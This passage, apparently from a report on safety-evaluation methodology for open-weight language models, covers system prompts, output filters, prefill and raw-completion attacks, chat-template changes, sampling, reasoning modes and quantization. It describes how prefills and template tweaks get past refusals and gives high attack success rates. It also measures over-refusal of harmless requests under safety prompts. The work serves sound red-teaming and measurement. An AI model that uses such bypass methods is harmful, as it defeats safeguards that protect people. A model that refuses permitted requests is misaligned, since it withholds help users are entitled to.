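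|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| Generic | 63.0% | 12.4% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 24.0% |

With the safety prompt, the model refused 39 more unsafe requests and 27 more harmless ones than it did with no prompt. Ordinary users would see fewer false refusals than this, because few of their questions resemble XSTest's. But most services receive far more harmless requests than unsafe ones, so even a small increase in the false refusal rate can affect many people.

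A safety prompt can also make other answers worse. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.8% without a system prompt and 57.1% with the long safety prompt. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

Mistral measured how safety prompts affect response quality using MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's guardrail prompt and 6.38 with the prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2. Mistral also asked its own model and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, each with its developer's prompt, how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral 7B answered correctly and Llama 2-Chat declined. This is only one example, chosen by a competitor, but it shows why someone might delete a safety prompt without bad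 intent.

A prompt could raise refusals by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it readier to refuse both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

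$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses both kinds more readily.

For Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, these formulas give a $d'$ of about 1.34 with no prompt, 1.49 with the generic prompt and 1.50 with the safety prompt, while $c$ falls from 0.44 to 0.41 and then to −0.04. Compared with the generic prompt, the safety prompt made the model much more likely to refuse but practically no better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

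Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern on a larger scale. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and tested them on 13 models, ten of them open-weight. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. The average $c$ was 0.302 under the refusal prompts and 0.553 under the answering prompts. For a typical model in the study, with a $d'$ of 2.4, a shift of that size would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

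The prompts had much less effect on $d'$. Its average ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities, whereas it ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 across the open-weight models. More detailed instructions made the models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably improve their choices. A builder who wants a model that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should probably focus on choosing the weights and use the prompt to adjust how readily it refuses.

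The study's main analysis is limited because it compares prompts only with one another and leaves out the condition with no prompt. The automatic grader used only the answers, and it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 of them. It did particularly badly on answers that declined the harmful part of a request and offered a safe alternative, often labelling them as compliance, so a prompt that encourages such answers could look less safe than it is.

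### Filters, and the two conditions for DeepSeek-R1

External safeguards raise the same reporting problem. Suppose a filter blocks a share $b$ of a model's harmful answers. If $R$ is the harmful compliance rate without the filter, the rate with it is

$$R_{\text{filtered}} = R\,(1 - b)$$

A published rate of 2% could come from a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests and a filter that blocks nothing, or from a model that complies with 40% and a filter that blocks 95% of the harmful answers. A customer of the filtered service faces the same risk in both cases, but someone who downloads only the weights gets a model that complies twenty times as often in the second case.

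*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the model's safety results with and without the risk control system used on DeepSeek's official service. As part of that system, a language model receives the user's question, the answer and a list of safety standards, then explains whether the answer complies and names any standard it breaks. DeepSeek judged the model's own safety to be moderate compared with other leading models, and superior with the risk control system running.

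Outside researchers judged the model alone more harshly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully, and attributed this to a lack of extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. These findings are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's result with risk control, but the disagreement is much smaller when its result without risk control is reported too.

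DeepSeek tested other companies' models through their services, so those results include any external filters. The result for DeepSeek-R1 with risk control is therefore the fairer comparison between services. The result without risk control puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage, because it compares the model alone with some services that have filters, but it is the one that describes the downloaded weights.

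DeepSeek also published the instructions for its reviewer, so another host could rebuild at least that part of the system. The host might want to change the standards in those instructions first, because one of them requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, which differ between countries. A host that changes the standards can no longer rely on DeepSeek's result.

### When the host keeps the prompt in place

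For a hosted model, testing with the safety prompt can be appropriate. xAI puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation that reaches Grok 4 Fast through its paid interface. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) explains that customers can write their own system message, but xAI adds it after the safety prompt, which they can't delete. xAI also filters the input.

With these protections, the model answered 0% of harmful requests, rounded to the nearest percentage point. It also answered 0% when testers put a jailbreak in the user's message, and at most 1% when they put one in the system message.

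xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) credits the prompt with much of this, saying that it "greatly reduces" harmful answers. xAI doesn't give the rate without it. That is a minor gap for the service's customers, who always get the prompt. If xAI released the same weights for download, the missing figure would become the important one, because users could then start from an empty system message.

xAI also chose its tests according to what each group of users could change. The consumer version of Grok 4 didn't accept custom system prompts, so xAI tested jailbreaks in the system message only for the version sold to developers. This is a sensible rule, and for open weights it leads to a much longer list of tests, since the user can change every setting.

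xAI did publish results with and without an instruction in one area, honesty. It tested Grok 4 Fast on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The model gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning on and 63% with it off. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The instruction wasn't part of xAI's own deployed prompt, so xAI recommended it, along with reasoning, to developers who need truthful answers. Those developers can see that the instruction lowers the rate by 26 percentage points with reasoning on but only 9 with it off. An open-weight developer could report the effect of a recommended safety prompt in the same way.

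### Is the recommended setup enough?

A developer could defend publishing only the result with the recommended prompt. Careful builders will use that prompt, so that result best estimates the risk in their products. A result without the prompt describes a setup the developer advised against, and may get all the attention if journalists prefer the larger number.

Developers can also reasonably leave some restrictions to the system prompt. Mistral presented its guardrail prompt as an optional way for users to choose their own balance between usefulness and restriction. A crime novelist might want fewer restrictions than a school using the same weights. If critics judge models only by their results without a system prompt, developers may train more refusals into the weights, where the novelist can't easily remove them.

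These are good reasons to publish the recommended result and explain it, but weaker reasons to leave out the result without the prompt. Downloaders can remove the prompt, and false refusals give even well-meaning users a reason to do so. Independent testers may not use it either. SORRY-Bench tested most of its 56 models with no system prompt. A developer who publishes only the recommended result can therefore expect outsiders to report a higher rate for the same weights, and readers will struggle to see that both figures are correct.

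Someone who carefully writes their own system prompt can't assume that it will preserve most of the safety benefit. In the SORRY-Bench tests, replacing the safety prompt with one about helpfulness raised the rate of compliance with unsafe requests by only two percentage points for Llama 3 8B, but by fifteen for Llama 3 70B, which lost nearly all the protection. The effect differed this much even though both models came from the same developer and generation.

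A developer could cover most of this by testing the model with the recommended prompt, a generic prompt and no prompt, and publishing the share of harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused with each. The extra work is modest for a company that has just trained a large model. In the SORRY-Bench study, the fine-tuned Mistral grader graded a full set of answers in about 11 seconds.

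## Should prefilled answers and raw completion be standard test conditions?

People who run a model's weights themselves can write the start of its answer (a prefill) or drop the conversation format altogether (raw completion). Tests that vary only the system prompt cover neither. A prefill can take a model from refusing nearly every request to refusing almost none, so developers of open-weight models should test prefills routinely. They should also test raw completion, but the evidence on it is thinner and the results are easier to misread.

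### Who can write the start of an answer

A hosted service can block both prefilled answers and raw completion. Anthropic blocks prefills on Claude Fable 5, and Kien Do, of the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer telling a developer that there were "no plans to allow pre-fill". But some hosts accept prefills. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran theirs on DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service for developers.

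Whether a host allows prefilling matters most for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when each is rounded to four bits, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Very few individuals can run that at home, so most people who want to prefill its answers will need a host that allows it. Any organisation with enough hardware can run the model itself.

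### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a model very unlikely to produce a full harmful answer just by making it unlikely to begin one. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, but finishes nine out of ten that it begins. It looks very safe in an ordinary test, where it complies about 0.09% of the time. If the user supplies the beginning, it complies 90% of the time.

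Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared the chat model with its base model at each position $k$ in those answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

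Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

They also ran the reverse experiment, starting the base models' answers with a short refusal. Harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Neither model had refusal training, but continuing to refuse is the natural way to complete an answer that begins with a refusal.

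The likely cause is that models see few training examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. People who write example answers don't write them this way. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

### What training against it has achieved

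If that account is right, a developer can fix part of the problem by showing the model how to recover. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, mixed with harmless conversations. With 40 tokens of harmful answer already in place, the harmful compliance rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. (They seem to have kept Meta's safety-focused system prompt in place throughout, so the prompt did little to prevent the original 57.0%.)

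This is a large gain for little training, but the test conditions were favorable. The model was trained on openings of up to 100 tokens from harmful answers, then tested on shorter openings of the same kind. It also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Later results are more uneven. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method aimed at jailbreaks in the user's request. The researchers also tested it on prefills, where the average rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the five stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two still averaged at least 46%. The researchers concede that some models may need training on prefills specifically. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), models that learned to write a refusal suited to the request resisted longer prefills better than models that learned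 a stock refusal.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. This spreads the effect of safety training over more tokens. But the assessment is part of the model's output, so the method needs a test in which the user controls that output from the start.

Other defences work while the model is generating. *J-Anchor* (2026) describes some that adjust the probabilities of the next token and others that steer the model's internal state towards refusal. These may suit a hosted service, but anyone who downloads open weights can leave them out, like any external filter. Some also protect only the first few tokens of the answer. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), SafeDecoding guards the first two tokens and MOGU the first five, and a prefill may already occupy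 those positions.

### How large the gap is

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports the broadest measurement, covering 50 open-weight models from six providers. The main set had 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried each request with five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefill, for 115 attempts per request.

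With the most effective kind of prefilled answer for each model, the attack success rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. It was only about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. When an attack counted as successful if any of 115 attempts worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

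Prefilling also works on newer models. On 9 November 2026, four days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% with a prefill that used the same short text every time. The 99.4% is the top of a range, so the typical rate could be lower. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 0.3% would think this was one of the safest models available.

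### What a prefill result should state

Prefills vary widely in effectiveness. In the 50-model study, one of the simplest had an average success rate of 19.6% across six leading models, and the most effective had 73.7%. A developer could use only the simple one and still truthfully report that it had tested with prefills.

The report should therefore state how closely the prefill was tailored to the request and the model. The Kimi test used one fixed text for every request. Most of the prefills in the larger study were written for each request, but not for a particular model. When Struppek and colleagues then tailored a prefill to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the attack success rate rose from about 32% to 54.8%. Tests with a generic prefill can seriously underestimate what someone who has studied the model can do.

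Placement can matter even more. These are results for gpt-oss-120b on the same 179 requests:

| Where the prefill went | Fitted to the model? | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No | Any of the 115 attempts | 25% |
| Final answer, with the reasoning left empty | No | Any of the 115 attempts | At least 99% |
| Final answer, with the reasoning left empty | No | Any of five versions of the best kind | 92.2% |
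| Reasoning, as far as the description allows one to tell | Yes | The fitted prefill | 92.2% |

OpenAI could honestly have published the 25% as its prefill result. The report should also record what the model did with the prefill, since the software or the model may not handle it as the tester intended. When Struppek and colleagues tried to skip the reasoning stage in recent Qwen3 models, the models mostly reasoned anyway.

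Results also depend on which text the grader reads. When given a prefill in their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several other models often wrote detailed harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. A grader that read only the final answer would have recorded a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as harmful, which seems right for open-weight models because the user can also read the reasoning.

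The grader might also give the model credit, or blame, for words the tester wrote. If the grader sees a prefill that sounds cooperative, an answer that never provides what was requested may still look like compliance. The problem is worse when the prefill is part of a real harmful answer, as it was for Qi and colleagues. Struppek and colleagues showed their two graders only the request and the model's continuation. This keeps the tester's words out of the score, though a continuation can be hard to judge without its beginning.

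A harmful answer can also be wrong or useless. Struppek and colleagues tried to exclude useless answers by counting only those that one grader scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness and the other labelled harmful. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. They expected most to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions, which is a reasonable assumption for the general questions they asked but less so for difficult technical ones.

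The best substitute for checking harmful answers is to measure performance on harmless tasks under the same prefill. Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. Generic prefills with the reasoning left empty lowered its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points in almost every case, while the fitted prefill lowered it by 4.8. The model had therefore lost much of its ability to reason in the first of the table's two 92.2% entries, but had kept nearly all of it in the second.

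Performance tests also show protections that a compliance rate would miss, because a model that agrees to help may lack the knowledge to do so. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the reduction is modest, but a prefill can't restore the missing data.

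Finally, every prefill result needs a result without the prefill, on the same requests and with the same number of attempts. Suppose a model complies with a request on 1% of draws. Over 115 independent draws, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{115} \approx 0.69$$

If a model sometimes gives harmful answers without a prefill, sending each request many times can be enough to produce a high attack success rate. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so most of its nearly 100% rate of harmful answers with prefills can't be attributed to the prefills.

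Tests that compare results with and without a prefill should also keep the other settings fixed. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test, the model refused every direct request but complied with 99.6% when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used a prefill. That attack also relied on access to the system message, so the difference can't be attributed to the prefill alone, though 99.6% is a fair measure of what a user with full access can achieve.

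### What a raw-completion result should state

An instruction-tuned model that receives a question as plain text may answer it, refuse it, or continue the text as if it came from a quiz or a novel. A harmful compliance rate counts these continuations the same way as refusals. If 100 harmful requests produce 10 harmful answers, 10 refusals and 80 continuations, the rate is 10%, but the model complied with half of the 20 requests it answered or refused. A report should give the shares of answers, refusals and continuations separately.

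A report of raw-completion results should also give the share of harmless questions that the model answers in that format. If that share is 20%, the model is mostly failing to recognise questions, and a low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence of safety. This control is essential for gpt-oss, because OpenAI warns that the model won't work correctly outside its own format.

Some evidence suggests that refusals would weaken without the markers for the assistant's turn, which raw completion removes. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted these markers partway through an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. The state separated harmful from harmless content far more clearly at the markers than at the last word the model had written, and a generic token such as a line break worked much less well. The markers apparently help to bring out the model's own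 recognition of harm. However, the researchers added markers and read an internal signal, rather than removing markers and counting harmful answers, so the experiment is a reason to run that test but can't substitute for its result.

Testers also need to record the exact string that reached the model, since some software applies a chat template automatically. A template with altered markers is a different condition from no template. If a raw-completion prompt already contains the start of an answer, the test combines raw completion with a prefill, and the tester should label the result as both.

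The fields for the two conditions overlap enough to share one form:

| Field | Prefill | Raw completion |
|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | Fixed, written for each request, or fitted to the model; length in tokens | The request alone, or the request inside other text |
| Position | Reasoning or final answer; whether the model still reasoned | Whether any markers or start tokens remained |
| Text graded | Whether the grader saw the prefill, the reasoning or both | Where the tester cut off the continuation |
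| Outcomes | Harmful answers and refusals, including refusals that follow harmful reasoning | Harmful answers, refusals and text that is neither |
| Usefulness | Accuracy on harmless tasks with the same kind of prefill | Share of harmless questions answered, and accuracy |
| Comparison | Same requests, attempts and other settings, without the prefill | Same requests, attempts and other settings, with the template |

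### Objections to making them standard

Safety reports should include the prefill result because regulators and developers have to plan for hostile users as well as ordinary ones. The result should appear on its own line, next to the direct result, and the two should never be averaged, because few ordinary users will ever meet either prefilled answers or raw completion. A figure of 99.4% may scare off a company whose customers can't write the start of a reply, while attackers would learn nothing new from it.

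A harder objection to answer is that hostile users have other options. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak typed into the user's turn worked every time and took about 15 minutes of effort, compared with 150 minutes for the prefill. Anyone can also remove refusals from the weights at little expense. The prefill test therefore added little to what the jailbreak had already shown about V4-Pro.

Testing with prefilled answers adds much more for a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks. In OpenAI's jailbreak table, gpt-oss-120b produced unsafe output at most about 2% of the time, whereas the best generic prefill in the FAR.AI study succeeded on 92.2% of requests. The requests, graders and number of attempts differed, so the two figures don't give an exact gap, but nobody could have predicted the prefill result from the jailbreak result.

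Developers will almost certainly train against whatever prefill becomes the standard, and some of that training would make models safer. When Qi and colleagues taught Llama 2-Chat to recover from harmful openings, its harmful compliance also fell from 54.9% to 11.3% under varied sampling settings, and from 36.5% to 18.4% when an optimised string followed the request. However, a model could learn to recognise only the standard text. A fixed prefill is still worth keeping for comparing models, provided that testers also use a private set of prefills, which they replace regularly, and at least one prefill fitted to the model being tested.

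Raw completion takes little work to add, since it uses the same requests with less text around them. For now, it makes sense to run it on every instruction-tuned release and to treat the rate of harmful responses as meaningful only if the model also answers most harmless questions in that format.

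## Do chat templates, sampling and reasoning settings change the result?

Chat templates, sampling and reasoning settings can change the result, but the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model. *SORRY-Bench* reports that removing the markers from the chat template raised Llama 2-Chat 7B's compliance with unsafe requests from 14% to 44%, while Llama 3 8B's stayed at 22%. People change the template, temperature, reasoning mode and precision for ordinary reasons, often without noticing because their software chose the value.

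### Altered chat templates

Changing the chat template changes the tokens that come before the model's answer. Refusals could plausibly depend on those tokens, because developers train models to refuse using one exact format. Qi and colleagues also found that refusal training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, which come directly after the template's last marker.

In the SORRY-Bench test, removing the markers also raised the rate for Llama 2-Chat 70B (12% to 28%) and Gemma 7B (18% to 26%), but slightly lowered it for Llama 3 70B (35% to 33%). Removing every marker amounts to raw completion, but much smaller errors can matter too. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), adding one character to the end of the template bypassed refusals in six of eight open models with about 7 billion parameters. Vicuna and Guanaco then complied with every harmful request.

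Anyone who writes a template by hand could leave a stray character in it, and users of those eight models had little to copy from. Only four of the developers described the template in their papers, and only five included one with the weights on Hugging Face. These models are old, though, and the Llama 3 results suggest that later training can make refusals depend less on the markers.

A template's output can also change without anyone editing the template, because some templates insert the current date. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) fixed the date in Llama 3.2's template to keep runs comparable. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), changing only the date markedly changed how likely gpt-oss-20b was to get stuck repeating itself. Lin and colleagues had no time to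 study this effect properly, but the date is easy to record.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

The odds between a token that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer depend on their scores $z$ and the temperature $T$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{refuse}}}{p_{\text{comply}}} = e^{(z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}})/T}$$

Suppose a model can open its reply in only two ways, with a refusal or with a harmful answer, and the refusal's score is 4 points higher. The model then begins a harmful answer about 0.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 1.8% at 1.0 and 12% at 2.0. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, it always begins with the refusal.

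Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured this effect on seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. At a temperature of 2.0, the models kept 91.9% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8-27B kept only 84.0% on jailbreak-style requests. When the researchers drew ten answers per request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests that a model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. (Some of these requests were harmless, so not all of the lost refusals were a safety failure.)

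A temperature of 2.0 is far above the 0.7 that SORRY-Bench uses as a common setting. At ordinary temperatures, the average rate changes much less. Under greedy decoding, SORRY-Bench's rates shifted by one to five points, rising for four models and falling for two.

Results for individual requests are less stable than averages, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 5–12% of requests got different labels from different seeds at temperature zero, and 13–24% did at 1.0. Yet the overall compliance rate was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because some answers had become too incoherent to count.

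The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. About 89% of the copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many borderline requests will therefore need more samples than one made up of clearly harmful ones.

Some reasoning models seem more sensitive to temperature. In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changing top-p and top-k made no significant difference. According to SORRY-Bench, Huang and colleagues observed in 2023 that sampling settings can noticeably affect safety. The later results support this most clearly at high temperatures.

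Greedy decoding can cause its own failures, although it seems neutral because it removes randomness. Lin and colleagues report that under greedy decoding, gpt-oss-20b fell into endless repetition on 162 of 200 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark. A model that never finishes reasoning gives no harmful answer, so its harmful compliance rate may be misleadingly low. In a separate test on 30 harmful prompts without the chat template, the same model produced no harmful answers under greedy decoding and two under its default sampling. Two answers are too few to estimate a rate, but repetition might explain the difference.

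For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding but 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen therefore suggests taking one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These sample sizes are enough to find the model's usual response, but estimating how often a persistent user would get at least one harmful answer takes many more samples.

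### Reasoning effort and disabled thinking

If $r$ is the reasoning a model writes before its answer $a$, the probability of that answer to request $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Turning thinking off leaves $r$ empty. Reasoning could make refusals more likely by letting the model work out that a request is harmful, or less likely by letting it justify helping.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are useful for testing the effect of reasoning settings because the same weights run with thinking on or off. The table gives the share of final answers that an automatic judge labelled harmful in two studies, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025).

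| Study | Qwen3 size | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Latif and colleagues | 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

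Thinking raised the rate in every row, although the increase for the 8B model in the first study was not statistically significant. *SafeRBench* (2025) found instead that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made the middle sizes safer, with more refusals. The studies scored harm differently, which may explain the disagreement. A developer can't assume that turning on thinking will make a model safer or riskier.

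The 8B model's rate with thinking off also differs by a factor of nearly two between the studies in the table. The studies used different requests and judges, and Latif and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B models at 4-bit precision. Each study compares the two modes fairly, but readers would learn very little from comparing a figure from one study with a figure from another.

Some responses contain no final answer, for instance because the reasoning used up the token limit, and a missing answer isn't a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the share of responses that reach an answer. When they compared only requests answered in both modes, the increase for the 4B model grew from 2.5 points to 3.2. Turning reasoning off also may not stop it completely. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty on a mathematics problem but wrote phrases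 such as "wait" in the answer, as if it were still reasoning.

Some developers publish the thinking model as a separate download. The final Think version of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests and the Instruct version to 3.9%, but these are two sets of weights with different training, so the gap doesn't show the effect of a reasoning setting. In gpt-oss, the reasoning level is a setting within the same model. OpenAI's model card doesn't give refusal rates for each level, and the Qwen3 results are a good reason to ask for them.

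### Reduced precision

Rounding replaces the weights $w$ with $w + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rounding error. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, which makes the file about a quarter the size of the original. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy with a single command and checks only that the model is still capable.

Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies and found shifts in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. When Qwen2.5-3B had to continue an answer that had already begun to comply, its harmful rate rose from 18.0% at full precision to 24.2% at 4 bits. Based on human labels, that increase was about 19 points, with a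 wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

With 8-bit copies, the labels changed for 3% to 10% of requests in the prefilled test, but the overall rates didn't change significantly. A few changed answers are therefore poor evidence that rounding has affected safety.

Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Random and shuffled errors had an average effect close to zero, while reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift. The result therefore depends on exactly how the software rounds, and "4-bit" is too vague a description. For example, rounding Qwen2.5-3B to an average of 5 bits per weight raised the harmful rate by 4.1 points with MLX, Apple's machine learning software, but caused no significant shift with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally.

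The usual quality check can miss these changes. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. The format's name doesn't reliably predict the effect either. MXFP4 is the 4-bit format of the published gpt-oss weights, but converting Llama-3.2-3B to it after training lowered compliance by 16 percentage points.

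These are three small models, and Kaya supplied all the human labels. But earlier audits also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covers 4-bit and 2-bit methods and, by Kaya's account, found none consistently safest across 66 compressed variants. Another audit Kaya cites found changes in refusal of up to 57 points with some methods, but no more than 3 with llama.cpp's common 4-bit format. That format may be a sensible choice for people who need a small file, though testing the particular copy is safer than relying on these results.

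### How two honest evaluators can disagree

Suppose two evaluators run Kaya's jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.2-3B. One uses the original weights and reports 45.0%, while the other uses MLX's default 4-bit conversion and reports 34.8%. Both accurately describe their configuration as "Llama-3.2-3B, default settings", but they would disagree about whether it is safer than a model that scores 40%.

A hosting provider could cause the same discrepancy by serving a compressed copy or using its own template or default temperature. Kaya compared programs for local use, so the results don't show how much paid hosts differ, but hosts have to make the same choices.

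Benchmarks also have their own defaults. According to SORRY-Bench, the TrustLLM benchmark uses a temperature of 1, while an early MLCommons safety benchmark used 0.01. SORRY-Bench took some system prompts from open-source software, which gave Qwen and Vicuna generic prompts while most models had none. It ran OpenAI's o1 models at a temperature of 1.0, the only value the service allowed.

The wording of the requests can matter more than any of these settings. SORRY-Bench reworded its requests in 20 ways. The persuasive rewordings raised Llama 3 8B's compliance by 23 to 38 percentage points, whereas removing the template markers made no difference and greedy decoding added one point.

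### What a report needs for replication

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Exact version, any edits, the system prompt and any date that the template inserted |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, random seeds and maximum answer length |
| Samples per request | The number, and whether the score is an average, a majority label or "any harmful answer" |
| Reasoning mode | The level and how the tester set it; the share of responses that reached a final answer |
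| Precision | The exact file, bits per weight and conversion method |
| Software | Name, version and batch size; for a hosted model, the provider and date |

Maximum answer length is easy to overlook. Kaya stopped answers at 128 tokens, and the automatic judge's labels differed from the human labels on 27.9% of the answers that were cut off, compared with 12.9% of those that ended sooner. Many of the answers that were cut off had begun like a refusal and were only just starting to comply.

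The most reliable record of the chat template is the token sequence that reached the model. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token numbers, so the program could not format the conversation differently. A developer could publish the full sequence for one harmless request, and anyone repeating the test could compare it with the sequence their own software produces before running the rest.

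## Are base models tested before they are released?

Google DeepMind and DeepSeek published base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions in 2026, but neither reported separate safety results for the base models. Meta did report them for Llama 2 in 2023. The usual harmful compliance rate is hard to interpret for a base model, which continues text and, at least in principle, never learned to refuse. Other tests suit base models better, and some cover risks that testing the instruction-tuned version would miss.

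### Who uses a base model

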